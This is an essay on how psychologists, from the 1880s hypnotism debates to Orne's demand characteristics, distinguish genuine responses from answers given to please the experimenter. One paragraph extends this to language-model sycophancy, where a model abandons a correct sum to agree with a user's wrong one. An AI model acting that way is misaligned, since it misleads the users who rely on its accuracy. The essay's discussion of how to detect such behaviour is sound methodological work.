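# Telling genuine responses from answers given to please the experimenter

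## What a complaisant response is and what it can be mistaken for

People in psychological experiments usually try to work out the purpose of the study. Many also want it to succeed, so they may report what they think the experimenter hopes to hear. Such a report can match, word for word, that of someone who really saw or felt what they describe. Investigators of hypnotism encountered this problem in the nineteenth century, psychologists have developed methods to address it since the late 1950s, and researchers who test language models now face a version of it.

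In an early and simple case, the zoologist Émile Yung tested beginners he was teaching to use the microscope in Geneva. He put a preparation under the lens, described details that did not exist, and asked the students to describe what they saw. Very often they said they saw these details, and a few drew them. Yung described the exercise only briefly in *Le sommeil normal et le sommeil pathologique* (1883). In *La Suggestibilité* (1900), the French psychologist Alfred Binet called it the earliest methodical experiment he knew of on suggestion in normal people without any show of hypnotism, but he wanted more detail. He wrote that the students had perhaps drawn the details out of pure *complaisance*, to please the man who would later examine them, and that nothing proved they believed they had seen what they drew.

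Binet used "complaisance" to mean going along with the experimenter to please or oblige them, without a settled plan to deceive and often without believing what one says. His retelling includes no count of the students, no questioning of them afterwards and no group that looked at the slide without first hearing the description. A drawing alone cannot answer his objection, because several different states of mind would have produced the same drawing.

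### Five reasons for the same drawing

Binet does not say what imaginary details Yung announced, but suppose one was a fringe of fine hairs around a cell, and a student drew the hairs.

The drawing might be a *genuine response*, meaning that the thing under study produced it and the student would have drawn it even with no idea what the professor wanted. This is possible even on a slide without hairs, because beginners at a microscope see dust, air bubbles and their own eyelashes, and a student who had heard nothing might have drawn the same fringe.

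A response that looks complaisant might be *simulation*, which is deliberate faking. The student sees a bare cell, knows it, and draws hairs anyway, perhaps to avoid looking incompetent. Complaisance is a vaguer state. The student sees a blur and draws hairs to oblige the professor, who has said "hairs", without ever quite considering whether they were really visible.

A *suggestion effect* is a real change in what someone perceives, feels or believes that happens because someone else led them to expect it. Here the student sees hairs, although the slide has none, so the report is honest.

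Finally, there is *reasonable updating*, which means changing an answer because another person's statement is evidence, and only as far as that evidence warrants. A professor of zoology generally knows what is on his own slide, so a beginner who cannot yet focus the microscope has good reason to believe him. Binet distinguished this from suggestion, arguing that someone who changes their mind after receiving information has not obeyed a suggestion, because their own reasoning accepted the change. Suggestion in his strict sense is pressure that suspends a person's judgement and replaces it with someone else's.

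That distinction is harder to apply in practice than to define. Binet described an experiment in which Victor Henri and a colleague named Tawney showed people a compass with its two points apart, had them close their eyes, and then touched their skin with only one point. Most of the time people reported two points, and the wider the gap they had seen, the wider the gap they reported. Nobody had ordered them to do so, but they trusted the experimenter and had no reason to expect a trick, so Binet called this suggestion by confidence rather than by obedience. It was a suggestion effect if they felt two points, but reasonable updating on false information if they felt something indistinct and inferred two points from what they had just seen.

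The five explanations do lead to different expectations once the experimenter starts to change the situation.

| Explanation | What the student believes | What the student experiences | If the experimenter leaves | If the cue is reversed ("no hairs") | If honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine response | The hairs are there | Sees them | Report stays | Report stays | Report stays |
| Simulation | The hairs are not there | Does not see them | Pretence stops, unless the student suspects a watcher | Report follows the new cue | Student admits seeing nothing, if the reward outweighs the motive for faking |
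| Complaisance | Unsure, or has not asked | Nothing definite | Report fades | Report follows the new cue | Report mostly gives way |
| Suggestion effect | The hairs are there | Sees them | Report stays, at least for a while | Experience changes, if the student believes the new cue | Report stays |
| Reasonable updating | The hairs are probably there, since an expert says so | Sees little, or a smudge that could be hairs | Belief stays | Belief changes as far as the new statement is credible | "I am told they are there; I cannot make them out" |

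Reversing the cue identifies the genuine response but does little to distinguish the other four explanations, because under each of them the report can reverse with the cue. To separate complaisance from reasonable updating, an experimenter would do better to change who gives the cue. An expert with no say over the student's marks should sway a reasonable student a good deal and a complaisant one much less. An examiner who admits he has never looked at the slide should sway the complaisant student much more than the reasonable one.

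These are expectations about ideal cases, and each test has a weak point. Having the experimenter leave the room does not help if the subject thinks someone is still watching. Orne (1970), in *From the subject's point of view, when is behavior private*, warned that a measure may seem unobtrusive to the investigator but not to the subject, so someone has to find out which of the two is deceived. Evans and Orne (1971), in *The disappearing hypnotist*, recall an earlier experiment in which people pretending to be hypnotized kept up the act through a staged power failure, apparently because they suspected they were being watched.

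Opposite suggestions can produce opposite results without showing whether the responses are genuine. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a colour word appears, and they make mistakes when the word and the ink disagree. *Placebo-Suggestion Modulates Conflict Resolution in the Stroop Task* reports an experiment in which one group was led to expect fewer errors and another to expect more. Interference from the words went down in the first group and up in the second, in the accuracy of the answers but not in their speed. The researchers conceded that a wish to please could account for this. People can make extra mistakes on purpose and may avoid a few by taking more care, so the pattern fits complaisance about as well as it fits a real change in how they handled the conflict.

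The nearest thing to a test of rewarding honesty is a 1966 experiment by Juhasz and Sarbin, described by the psychologists Corneille and Lush in *Sixty years after Orne’s American Psychologist article*. Participants had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt, which it did not. In interviews afterwards, about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted it. That is a lot to say out of politeness, so it is some evidence that suggestion made at least some of them taste salt. But they risked nothing by saying so, since there was no trial and the interviewer was part of the same study. Real money would make a firmer test, provided it rewarded participants for reporting what they themselves tasted. If it rewarded correct answers, a participant who trusted the experimenter would still say "salt" in good faith, even without tasting any.

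### Cues, and which way they push

Complaisant responses arise from what the American psychiatrist Martin Orne named *demand characteristics*, all the cues in an experiment from which a subject can work out what the experimenter expects to find. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) included campus rumours, what researchers said when recruiting, the experimenter, the look of the laboratory and the procedure itself. If people take the same test before and after some treatment, he remarked, even the dullest student knows that someone expects a change. Yung's students had an especially plain cue, because their professor told them the answer. Orne thought that no experiment could avoid such cues, because people look for a purpose in whatever a researcher asks them to do and will guess at one from very little evidence.

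The term refers to the cues, not to what people do with them. Orne believed that subjects respond to them largely without conscious intent. Corneille and Lush distinguish people who fake a result, people who deliberately imagine it and so come to feel something, and people who use *phenomenological control*, the ability to bring about a felt experience that fits a suggestion without noticing that one is producing it. This ability varies from person to person. It is one way a suggestion effect could arise, and someone using it would sincerely deny having tried to please anyone.

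The cues do not always push subjects towards the result the experimenter wants. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose of a study without making it obvious. When subjects become fully aware of what the experimenter hopes for, he wrote, they tend to try so hard to be honest that they bias the results in the opposite direction. Corneille and Lush also describe "reactant" participants, who work against the hypothesis to assert their independence or because they worry about how someone will judge them, and mention survey trolls, whose joke answers may inflate the measured level of belief in conspiracy theories. A subject who is trying to help can also spoil a study by guessing the wrong hypothesis.

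The wish to look good can also hide an effect. Orne wrote in *Hypnotically Induced Hallucinations* (1962) that people play down or deny having hallucinated because most of their neighbours think anyone who sees things that are not there is crazy. *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* notes that in studies of the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own, faking and imagining can produce false positives and reactance can produce false negatives.

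### One equation with two unknowns

Orne proposed, as a working assumption, that two sets of variables determine what a subject does in an experiment: the ones the experimenter means to study, and the demand characteristics as the subject perceives them. For a study that compares two conditions, the simplest way to write this down is a sum:

**observed difference = effect of the treatment + difference in the pressure to please between the conditions**

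The last term stands for what the pressure does to the answers, in the same units as the answers, and it can be negative.

The same data can arise whether or not people's answers are shaped by their reaction to the experimenter. In an invented example, 60 out of 100 people who practise a breathing exercise report less pain, against 40 out of 100 who sit quietly. The difference of 20 percentage points is the effect of the exercise plus any difference between the groups in how their reaction to the researcher changed their answers. If both groups felt the same pressure to please, the exercise accounts for the whole difference, and 20 = 20 + 0. If the exercise is useless but the people who did it guessed what it was for and answered accordingly, then 20 = 0 + 20. If the exercise helps 30 people in every 100 but some of them, irritated by an over-eager researcher, refuse to say so, then 20 =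 30 − 10.

The usual remedies for a doubtful result do not solve this problem. Testing 10,000 people in each group would make the figure of 20 more exact but would not show how it divides. Random assignment makes the groups alike before the experiment starts, but the cues begin to differ once it is under way. A second laboratory that follows the same script will also reproduce the cues. Corneille and Lush likewise point out that when expectations differ between the treatment and control groups, nobody can tell the effect of the expectations from the effect of the treatment.

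Another comparison, in which only one of the two terms can vary, helps separate them. Suppose (the numbers are still invented) that a third group of 100 does an exercise known to be useless but has every reason to think it will work, and 55 of them report less pain. That is 15 more than the 40 who sat quietly, so the second term is 15 points, which leaves 5 for the real exercise. This arithmetic assumes that the third group feels the same pressure as the first and that the two terms can simply be added. They can't be if, for instance, nearly everyone in a group already reports relief, because pressure then can't raise the number much further.

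Those 15 points are also a mixture. Some of the people in the third group may have said what the researcher wanted to hear, while others felt less pain because they expected to. Someone testing the exercise can subtract both effects together, but a psychologist who studies expectation has to tell them apart.

Baseline rates can be surprisingly high. In *An Experimental Study of "Hypnotic" (Auditory and Visual) Hallucinations*, Barber and Calverley (1964) gave 78 female volunteers direct suggestions to hear and see things that were not there, before hypnotizing any of them. 54% said that they heard the sounds, and 33% said that they saw the object. An experimenter who had hypnotized them first and asked afterwards could easily have attributed all of these reports to hypnosis. The percentages measure only what the women reported, so we can't tell from them how many actually heard or saw anything.

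### Two ways to be wrong

The same problem arises with a *language model*, a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or of its own unprompted answer. For example, a model might give 13 when asked for a sum, but 12 when the user adds that the answer is surely 12. There is no agreed way to fill in the columns on belief and experience for a program. The rest of the comparison carries over fairly well, since an experimenter can delete the user's opinion, reverse it, or attribute it to somebody else. As with students, a changed answer can also reflect reasonable updating rather than a wish to please, as when a model revises its answer because a doctor supplies a new test result.

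An investigator studying people or programs can mistake a complaisant answer for a genuine one, as Yung did if Binet's suspicion was right. The opposite error is to dismiss a real effect as complaisance. This is tempting because "they were only being polite" can explain almost any result from willing subjects, but that also makes the objection useless until someone says what observation would count against it.

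Subjects may even wrongly attribute their own responses to complaisance. Binet describes an experiment by the psychologist Boris Sidis at Harvard, who had people stare at a point on a screen for twenty seconds, then pulled the screen away to reveal a table with objects on it. They had agreed to perform an action of their own choosing as soon as the screen was removed. As he removed it, Sidis called out an action, such as striking the table three times, and in about half the trials they did as he said. When asked why, most said they had done it out of politeness. Sidis doubted that politeness could explain so many cases, and Binet agreed. One man had carried out the command like a reflex. Some of those who did not obey had stayed motionless, apparently unable to make the smallest movement, which is hard to explain as politeness.

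## Looking for signs that cannot be feigned: hypnotism in the 1880s and 1890s

A subject can say that there are hairs on a slide, or draw them, without seeing any. French doctors who studied hypnotism in the 1880s tried to avoid this problem by accepting only responses that a subject could not produce at will. They needed to repair hypnotism's reputation. It grew out of *animal magnetism*, a healing practice that the doctor Anton Mesmer brought from Vienna to Paris in the 1770s, and learned societies largely shunned it for most of the nineteenth century. Many educated people assumed that the subjects were faking and that the *operators*, who put them into the trance, were frauds or dupes.

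Opinion in France changed after 1882, when Jean-Martin Charcot, the neurologist who led research at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, presented a paper on hypnotism to the Academy of Sciences. Charcot regarded hypnosis as an abnormal state of the nervous system that occurred almost only in patients with hysteria, a diagnosis that then covered fits, paralyses and loss of feeling without visible injury. If he was right, hypnosis should have its own bodily symptoms, which a doctor could look for without relying on what the patient said.

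### Breathing, muscles and prisms

Alfred Binet and Charles Féré, a physician at the Salpêtrière, set out this method at length in *Animal Magnetism* in 1887. Binet would later doubt that Yung's students had seen what they drew. In the book, he and Féré blamed a lack of method for keeping magnetism out of science for so long, and they promised to describe only experiments they had verified themselves. They also wanted to secure the physical facts before turning to the mental ones. Two of their colleagues, Richer and Tourette, quoted in *The Fear of Simulation*, a history of these disputes, explained the same preference more bluntly: "one can always simulate a psychical phenomenon."

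Charcot divided hypnosis into three states, each with its own signs. The American psychologist William James described them in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). A sudden loud noise or a bright light threw a suitable patient into *catalepsy*, in which her limbs stayed wherever someone put them. When the doctor closed her eyelids, she passed into *lethargy*. She seemed unconscious and her muscles went slack, but if he pressed on a nerve, the muscles it controlled tightened and stayed tight (a *contracture*). Rubbing the top of her head brought on *somnambulism*, in which she talked and followed suggestions.

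Charcot's best-known test for faking used catalepsy. He raised a patient's arm and left it in the air while instruments traced the arm's movements and her breathing. *Hypnotism*, a textbook by the Berlin physician Albert Moll first published in German in 1889, reports that Charcot found no real difference in how long impostors and hypnotized patients could keep the arm up, but that their tracings differed. An impostor soon showed fatigue, with an unsteady arm and irregular breaths, whereas a hypnotized patient breathed calmly to the end and her arm did not perceptibly tremble. James accepted this as "proof positive against simulation" for that one symptom.

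The contractures looked harder still to fake, since a patient would have to know which muscles each nerve serves and then tighten only those.

Hallucinations were harder to verify, because the only evidence for them was the patient's word. Binet and Féré tested whether they behaved like physical objects. They suggested to a patient that she saw something, then put a prism in front of her eye. A prism can make a real object look double, and patients reported that the imaginary one doubled too. Mirrors and lenses also seemed to change the imaginary object as they would have changed a real one, and when a colour was suggested to patients, they reported seeing its complementary colour afterwards. The argument was that a patient who only claimed to see a bird would not know what a prism should do to it.

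Binet and Féré called the bodily signs "irrefutable proof of the sincerity of the experiments". They wrote that the fear of simulation had troubled magnetism throughout its history but was now, "for the informed and careful experimenter, a completely imaginary danger".

### Bernheim's coloured glasses

Hippolyte Bernheim, a professor of medicine at Nancy in eastern France, thought that the doctors at the Salpêtrière had misunderstood hypnosis. He believed that it was a mental state produced by suggestion, that nearly anyone could enter it, and that doctors could learn little about it from the bodily signs Charcot described.

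He and a colleague, Charpentier, repeated the prism experiments and found an ordinary explanation. According to Moll, the subject picks out a real mark near the imaginary object, sees the mark double through the prism, and concludes that the object should double too. In a dark room, or in front of a perfectly blank white screen, the doubling did not happen. The subjects were therefore learning what to report from what they saw through the prism. They were not necessarily lying, since someone who honestly sees a suggested bird might also see two of them when everything around it doubles. James, writing after this criticism, still listed the doubling among established findings.

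Bernheim's own optical experiment had a stranger outcome. Doctors who suspected a patient of pretending to be blind in one eye could use Stoeber's apparatus. The patient looks at six white letters, three behind green glass and three behind red, through spectacles with one green lens and one red one. The red lens blocks light from the green letters and the green lens blocks light from the red letters, so each eye sees only three. A patient who is really blind in one eye will read three letters, while one who is pretending, and cannot tell which letters reach which eye, is likely to read all six.

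Bernheim suggested to hypnotized women that they had gone blind in one eye, and Ganzinotty, the head of his clinic, tested them. They saw nothing with only the "blind" eye open but read all six letters with both eyes open, so Ganzinotty was tempted to conclude that they were faking. Bernheim disagreed, arguing that the blindness was imaginary and so "couldn't obey optical laws". In his view, the letters reached the brain from both eyes, and the imagination cancelled those from the "blind" eye only when the woman knew she was using it.

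James described experiments consistent with a suggestion effect. In one, an operator draws a line on paper and tells a hypnotized subject that it is not there. While the subject looks away, the operator surrounds it with other lines exactly like it. The subject then points out every new line, however many there are, and leaves out the original, so he must be recognizing it. In another version, the operator makes a red cross invisible by suggestion and has the subject stare at a dot beside it. When the subject turns to a blank sheet, he sees a bluish-green after-image of the cross. James concluded that such a subject has felt the cross without perceiving it. But a person who saw the cross and pretended not to would get the same after-image.

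Bernheim's test with coloured glasses has the same weakness. He would have taken three letters to mean that the subject was blind, and he took six to mean that she honestly imagined she was. That left no result that would have counted as faking, so although he may have been right about these women, the test could no longer show whether he was.

He relied instead on experience. He admitted that simulation was possible, even easy, but added that "it is even easier to believe in simulation where it doesn't exist". When one subject ate imaginary strawberries and another played a parish priest, he judged them sincere because their behaviour seemed real in a way he thought nobody could imitate. Moll and James argued similarly that anyone who could act that well, changing mood and character within seconds, would have gone on the stage. Moll also mentions a judge in Vienna who took the same fluency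 as a sign of fraud.

Moll described the signs that an experienced observer should look for. An impostor tends to exaggerate and to accept every suggestion at once, while real susceptibility grows gradually. An impostor opens his eyes when he thinks nobody is watching, but a hypnotized subject may open them whether or not he thinks he is being watched. A person who is awake begins to fidget out of boredom when the operator leaves him alone for a while, and Moll considered the absence of such movements an almost unmistakable symptom of hypnosis. These observations are sensible, but Moll drew them from people he had already sorted into honest and dishonest by eye. To check that sorting, he would have needed someone else to plant impostors among his subjects, as Orne later arranged.

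### How an honest patient could learn the symptoms

Moll denied that the two schools were divided over fraud. Bernheim's side had its own bodily signs, such as blisters that appeared after a suggestion. The schools disagreed about whether suggestion had also produced Charcot's signs, and even a sign that a person cannot control can depend on what the person expects.

Few people can blush on purpose, but a thought can make them blush. Moll cites the Italian physician Mantegazza, who said that at one time of his life he could redden a patch of his skin by thinking hard about it. Moll also describes a patient of the doctor Siemerling who had lost feeling on one side of the body and part of the sight on that side. Siemerling told the hypnotized patient that the feeling had come back. It did, and the eye on that side also recovered, although he had not mentioned it. Moll accepted this as objective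 evidence of hypnosis because he thought that eyesight was independent of the will and that only suggestion could have caused the recovery. The visual field is a slightly doubtful example, since the doctor has to ask the patient what she can see, but the same reasoning applies to signs that need no report.

Suppose a doctor presses a nerve in a hypnotized woman's arm and a single muscle tightens. Hardly anyone can do this on demand, so if she has never seen or heard of the test, she is very unlikely to be faking. Now suppose she has spent two months on a ward where she has watched other patients take the test every week. She has learned which movement follows which touch, and she expects her own arm to respond the same way. The doctor has also tested her many times, moving on quickly when nothing happened and calling in his colleagues when something did. By now the touch may make her muscle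 contract without any decision on her part. If so, a tracing of the muscle would correctly show that she isn't faking. But the contraction would no longer show that hypnosis by itself causes this response, because her expectation could have produced it.

This is why Moll thought contractures would matter only if they appeared instantly and from the start. He also pointed out that some hysterical patients have over-excitable muscles even when they are not hypnotized, so the sign could be genuine without being evidence of hypnosis.

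Several visitors to the Salpêtrière suspected that the patients there were responding to suggestion or training. Maehle (2014), in *The powers of suggestion*, recounts that Moll watched demonstrations of Charcot's three states and could not rule out that suggestion had produced them. Emanuel Mendel, a Berlin professor of psychiatry who otherwise opposed Moll, had also seen the demonstrations and was convinced that someone had prepared and trained the patients.

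Hypnotized subjects can be trained by accident. In a later edition of his book, Moll describes hypnotizing one man and telling him that he cannot speak, while happening to touch the man's left shoulder. A second hypnotized man sees this, and from then on he too cannot speak whenever Moll touches his left shoulder. An operator who had not noticed the first touch might conclude that pressure on the shoulder affects speech, and every repetition would strengthen the habit. By training, Moll writes, the subject learns "as it were, to 'read' the experimenter's thoughts". He compares this with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to tiny signals that the people around it did not know they were giving.

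Even if everyone involved acted in good faith, different operators would then get different symptoms, each reliable in its own laboratory. Subjects in Breslau imitated movements, while other researchers had subjects whose feelings changed when someone altered their posture. James thought a whole school could arise this way from a trick that one patient fell into by chance: "The first subject trains the operator, the operator trains the succeeding subjects".

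The Belgian scholar Joseph Delboeuf tested this directly. Moll reports that Delboeuf produced Charcot's stages artificially in one of his own subjects "in a very few hours". Since training can produce the stages this quickly, seeing them in a patient who has spent months in the hospital is no evidence that they occur naturally. A result from one subject cannot, however, establish how the Salpêtrière patients came by their symptoms. Another reason for suspicion, according to James, is that observers had reported the three stages as arising spontaneously only at the Salpêtrière, although operators anywhere could bring them about by suggestion.

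The Salpêtrière researchers knew of the danger. *Imperceptible Signs*, a study of what writers at the time called unconscious suggestion, cites Binet and Féré's warning that an operator's careless word or gesture can reveal the expected response to the subject. In their example, a subject hears an experimenter tell his assistant that he is about to check whether feeling has returned to the membranes of the eye, and the feeling then returns.

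In August 1886, a discussion at the Société de biologie in Paris led to a better remedy than having experimenters be careful about what they said. Jules Luys, a neurologist, had reported that a hypnotized woman reacted to drugs in sealed glass tubes that he held at some distance from her body. She vomited when the tube contained ipecacuanha, which causes vomiting if swallowed. Victor Dumontpallier, a doctor at another Paris hospital, suspected that she was responding to what Luys expected the drug to do. He and the physiologist Charles Richet proposed that the person running the test should not know what was in the tube, so that he could not give the answer away, however sharp the subject's senses were.

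James tried something similar with magnets, which some researchers thought could move a paralysis or a hallucination from one side of the body to the other. He blindfolded a subject who, he believed, had never heard of such effects, and obtained many of them. When he added an opaque screen, the effects no longer coincided with the approach of the magnet. The subject had probably been seeing past the blindfold, but James lost touch with him before he could confirm this.

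With these precautions an experimenter can find out whether a particular cue is responsible. Even an exact tracing cannot show this, because it records what the body did but not what the subject had learned to expect. Moll noted that hypnotized people tremble perceptibly in some cataleptic postures, and he warned against inferring fraud from the absence of any single symptom. He also doubted that the signs ruled out faking in every case, since gymnasts can hold the most strained postures and some people can change their heart rate at will. He thought an experimenter should first establish whether the subject could have produced the sign by practice, without hypnosis.

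### Pleasing without deceiving

Training explains how an honest subject might produce the expected symptoms without knowing it. Other subjects knew what they were doing and said afterwards that they had done it to oblige the operator. Writers of the time had no settled vocabulary for this. *Imperceptible Signs* finds that they sorted troublesome behaviour mainly by whether the subject acted in good faith, and then by whether he knew what he was doing. A simulator, such as a patient inventing symptoms to gain attention or a stage performer in league with a magnetizer, acted in bad faith. A complaisant subject also knew what he was doing but wanted only to please or obey the operator. Some authors distinguished complaisance from simulation, but more often they mentioned the two together.

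The philosopher Henri Bergson used the word simulation more broadly. His subject, who seemed to read a page through the back of a book, was reading its tiny reflection in the eye of the person holding it. Bergson called this "unconscious simulation", but admitted that a man acting in good faith was "not precisely a simulator".

Bernheim writes of both simulation and complaisance, though he does not always keep them apart. In one passage he says that an operator may meet "subjects who simulate knowingly or who, through complaisance, feel themselves obliged to simulate". Elsewhere he argues that the difference hardly matters. A subject may sincerely boast that he only pretended to sleep, but he "doesn't always know that he cannot not simulate", and his complaisance is "forced".

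Bernheim tried to demonstrate this with a young man whom he had put into a fixed pose and challenged to move. The man stayed still, and said he could have moved but had wanted to please Bernheim. Bernheim doubted this and repeated the experiment. This time the man said "there was not simply complaisance, there was material impossibility to resist the suggested act". Bernheim took the second statement as proof that the first had been wrong. *The Fear of Simulation* objects that both came from the same man in almost the same conditions, so Bernheim had no logical ground for believing one and rejecting the other. Also, by the second attempt the man knew which answer Bernheim had refused to accept, and an obliging person would have changed it.

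Moll reported a similar case. He hypnotized a man at least ten times before the man agreed that a suggested paralysis had really left him unable to move his arm. Until then, the man had believed he was keeping it still to oblige Moll. Perhaps he was slow to notice that he had lost control, much as most of Sidis's subjects attributed an almost reflex action to politeness. But he could also have changed his answer out of politeness, after at least ten sessions with a doctor who plainly hoped he would.

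Moll drew the distinction most clearly of these writers. He wrote that some subjects do what the experimenter wishes "to please him, but not to deceive him", and he refused to call this pure fraud because the wish to deceive was missing. One subject might shut his eyes to oblige the experimenter rather than trick him, and another might keep his closed because they were tired, although he could open them with a strong effort. Moll thought such cases shaded into real hypnosis so gradually that even an experienced operator could not always say how to classify a subject. His only means of telling the cases apart was practice in judging people.

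James described subjects who know that the object they are responding to is not there, smile at themselves, and may say on waking that they were shamming all along. Yet they sham again each time an operator hypnotizes them, until they have to admit that "it is something very different from the free voluntary shamming of waking hours". He compared it to being carried away by an impulse without one's will intervening. This plausibly describes how the state feels, but the evidence again comes from what subjects say after repeated sessions with an interested operator.

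Henri Beaunis belonged to the Nancy school but paid much closer attention to simulation than Bernheim did. According to Moll, Beaunis held that a hypnotized person's heartbeat responds to a suggestion at once, while someone who changes it deliberately needs a moment first. The French psychologist Pierre Janet thought memory was a much better guide than muscles. Neither test depends on why a subject might be pretending, so someone who slowed his heart to be helpful would show the same delay as an impostor.

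### The order to return in thirteen days

According to *On Hypnosis, Simulation, and Faith* (2000), the dispute over memory centered on a puzzle that the philosopher Paul Janet, Pierre's uncle, raised in 1884. An operator orders a hypnotized subject to come back in 13 days, then wakes him. The subject doesn't remember the order, but he returns on the thirteenth day. He must somehow have counted the days without knowing there was anything to count.

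*Thirteen days* (Leblanc, 2004) traces the competing solutions. Delboeuf in 1885 and Bernheim in 1886 proposed that the subject slips back into hypnosis from time to time, remembers the order, and forgets it again on coming out. Pierre Janet argued in 1886 that a second consciousness, separate from the main one, kept track of the time. The idea of *dissociation*, a splitting of the mind into parts that do not share knowledge, began with his argument.

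Each proposal fitted some observations. James notes that people carrying out a delayed order often seem to fall back into hypnosis while they do it, since they will accept new suggestions and afterwards deny all knowledge of the act. This fits what Delboeuf and Bernheim proposed, although James adds that in other cases the subject stays fully awake and struggles against the impulse. Delboeuf also found that subjects remembered the trance if he woke them in the middle of something they had begun during it, such as washing their hands. The memory was evidently still there and only had to be linked to waking life.

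Evidence in Janet's favour came from the English researcher Edmund Gurney, who gave subjects an order under hypnosis, woke them, and placed their hands on a planchette, a small board on wheels that holds a pencil. Some of them wrote out the order, or something connected with it, apparently without knowing what they were writing. James took this as a sign that some part of them was still thinking about the order.

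A more ordinary explanation is also possible: the subject remembers the order, counts the days, and says that he has forgotten because he thinks a hypnotized person should. Coming back on the right day does not rule this out, since anybody can keep an appointment. The planchette does not rule it out either, because a person who remembers an order can write it down and deny having meant to. The question is whether the forgetting is real, and there was no test for that equivalent to the breathing trace.

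Janet and Gurney hoped to detect feigned forgetting by checking for slips. In a case of his own, Moll told a hypnotized man to dip a handkerchief in warm water at bedtime and tie it twice round his throat. After waking him, Moll repeated the order but left out the word "twice". When asked what he had to do, the man said he would wrap it twice round his throat. On Janet and Gurney's reasoning, he had probably been lying about his memory. Moll disagreed, because he had seen such slips in subjects whom he trusted and who had often shown bodily symptoms too, and he thought the missing detail could surface automatically. Janet's own theory also allows for an honest slip, since a second consciousness that had kept the order might well supply the word. The slip proves that the man had stored the instruction, but all these explanations assume that he had, so it can't show which of them is right.

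Leblanc's article also describes some of Delboeuf's final reflections on simulation and the nature of hypnosis. In experiments on hypnotic crime, operators gave subjects a mock weapon and ordered them to kill. Bernheim had staged an imaginary murder of this kind, followed by a judicial interrogation. In 1890 James reported Delboeuf's view that the subject in such experiments is neither a fraud nor helpless, but goes along good-naturedly. He stabs with the dagger because he knows that it is pasteboard, and fires the pistol because he knows that there is no ball in it, but "for a real murder he would not be your man". If Delboeuf was right, the subject is obliging the operator in an experiment that both know to be safe, so his obedience is poor evidence of what he would do with a real knife.

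## Finding out what subjects think the experimenter wants

About seventy years after Delboeuf's remarks on the pasteboard dagger, Orne ran into a related difficulty. He wanted to test whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. This required a task that people who were not hypnotized would refuse, or at least soon give up, but he could not find one.

Thomas Menaker ran the trials, which Orne described in 1962. The tasks were meant to be boring or pointless, not painful. In one, each subject received a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits and had to add each pair of neighbouring numbers, 224 additions a sheet. The experimenter took the subject's watch, told him to keep working and said that he would return eventually. At one addition a second, without a break, the stack would have taken more than five days. Subjects generally kept going for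 several hours, and their work hardly got worse. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

Menaker then tried to make the task more frustrating. After each sheet, the subject took a card from a pile for his next instruction, which was always to tear the sheet he had just finished into at least 32 pieces and start another. The researchers expected people to stop once they noticed that the cards were all the same, but the subjects carried on for hours with little sign of hostility. When asked about the task afterwards, they always gave it a meaning, for example that it was a test of endurance.

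Each group had only three or four subjects, and Orne called the work highly informal, so we can't infer from these trials how common such persistence is. In a smaller demonstration, he and his colleagues showed that calling something an "experiment" changes how people respond to a request. Acquaintances who were asked for a favour and then told it was five push-ups usually asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in a short experiment asked "Where?" when given the same request.

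The explanation about endurance makes the behaviour sensible, because someone who thinks the researcher is testing his endurance does well by continuing, however pointless the sums. Orne (1979), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that every study contains two experiments, the one the investigator intends and the one the subject perceives. To learn how much the two differ, the investigator has to find out what the subject perceived.

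### Asking afterwards

The obvious method is to ask subjects after the experiment what they thought the experimenter wanted. Orne was amazed that some colleagues recruited human subjects but didn't use their ability to talk. But he also thought experimenters and subjects both had reasons to keep the conversation short.

Orne's example was a repetition of Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure, in which *confederates*, people secretly working for the experimenter, pose as fellow subjects and give wrong answers. Afterwards the experimenter asks, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" The subject says no, and the experimenter is relieved. If the subject had said yes, the experimenter would have had to discard the subject's results and replace him. The subject would have wasted his time, and he usually wants the study to succeed. Orne called this a "pact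 of ignorance" and added that Asch himself had taken great care to avoid it.

Orne advised interviewers to begin with a very general question, such as what the subject thinks the experiment is about, and to ask about details only much later. If the subject says "I don't know," the interviewer should encourage a guess. Orne found that most students, once encouraged, had quite definite ideas. Researchers can rate these guesses and check whether they correlate with what each subject did.

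It is usually best if the interviewer does not know how the subject behaved, since that knowledge could affect the questions. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, recommended bringing in a second investigator, but warned that a student who thinks this person is checking up on the experimenter may side with the experimenter and try to make him look good. It is also awkward for a subject to admit not believing the official explanation of the study, because that comes close to calling the experimenter a liar.

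Timing is another difficulty, because a subject may work out the purpose only in the last five minutes, or during the interview itself, and then describe an insight that had no influence on the results. For long experiments, Orne suggested stopping different groups at different points and interviewing each as if the study were over. Those subjects should not continue afterwards, since the questions will have made them think about the purpose. This method therefore requires more subjects. Orne thought researchers were more likely to do such interviews properly in a pilot study, while they still wanted to know what was going on.

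Many researchers seem not to ask subjects what they think the experimenter wants, or at least not to report asking. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Chester and Lasko examined experiments published in 2017 in a social psychology journal and found that only 31 of 348 experimental manipulations were followed by a *suspicion probe*, a question about whether participants had suspected anything.

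Orne's work on lie detection shows what a good interview can contribute. In 1952, Ellson and colleagues had measured the electrical response of the skin while people lied. They told some subjects that the machine had caught them and others that they had fooled it. On the next trial, those who thought they had been caught were harder to detect, and the others were easier. This was odd because police interrogators go to great lengths to convince suspects that the machine works, which would make their lies harder to detect if the finding held outside the laboratory.

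Orne and Gustafson repeated the experiment, got unclear results, and then interviewed the subjects. Many of the students believed that a lie detector works on normal people and that only habitual liars can beat it. These students therefore hoped to be caught, unlike criminal suspects.

Gustafson and Orne then varied what subjects believed about the lie detector. They told one group that it fails with psychopaths and habitual liars, and the other that highly intelligent, stable and mature people can fool it. Each subject drew a numbered card and kept the number secret while a recording of all the possible numbers played. The experimenter then told half of each group their correct number, as if he had caught them, and told the other half a wrong one, regardless of what the machine had recorded. In the next round, subjects who had got the outcome they wanted were harder to detect, whether they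 had wanted to be caught or to escape. Those who had been disappointed responded more strongly.

This could explain why students and suspects react differently to being caught. Charcot's school trusted bodily signs like the skin response, but here the response depended on what the subject had been hoping for. The interviews gave the experimenters a belief to vary, but the second experiment was needed to show that the belief affected the response.

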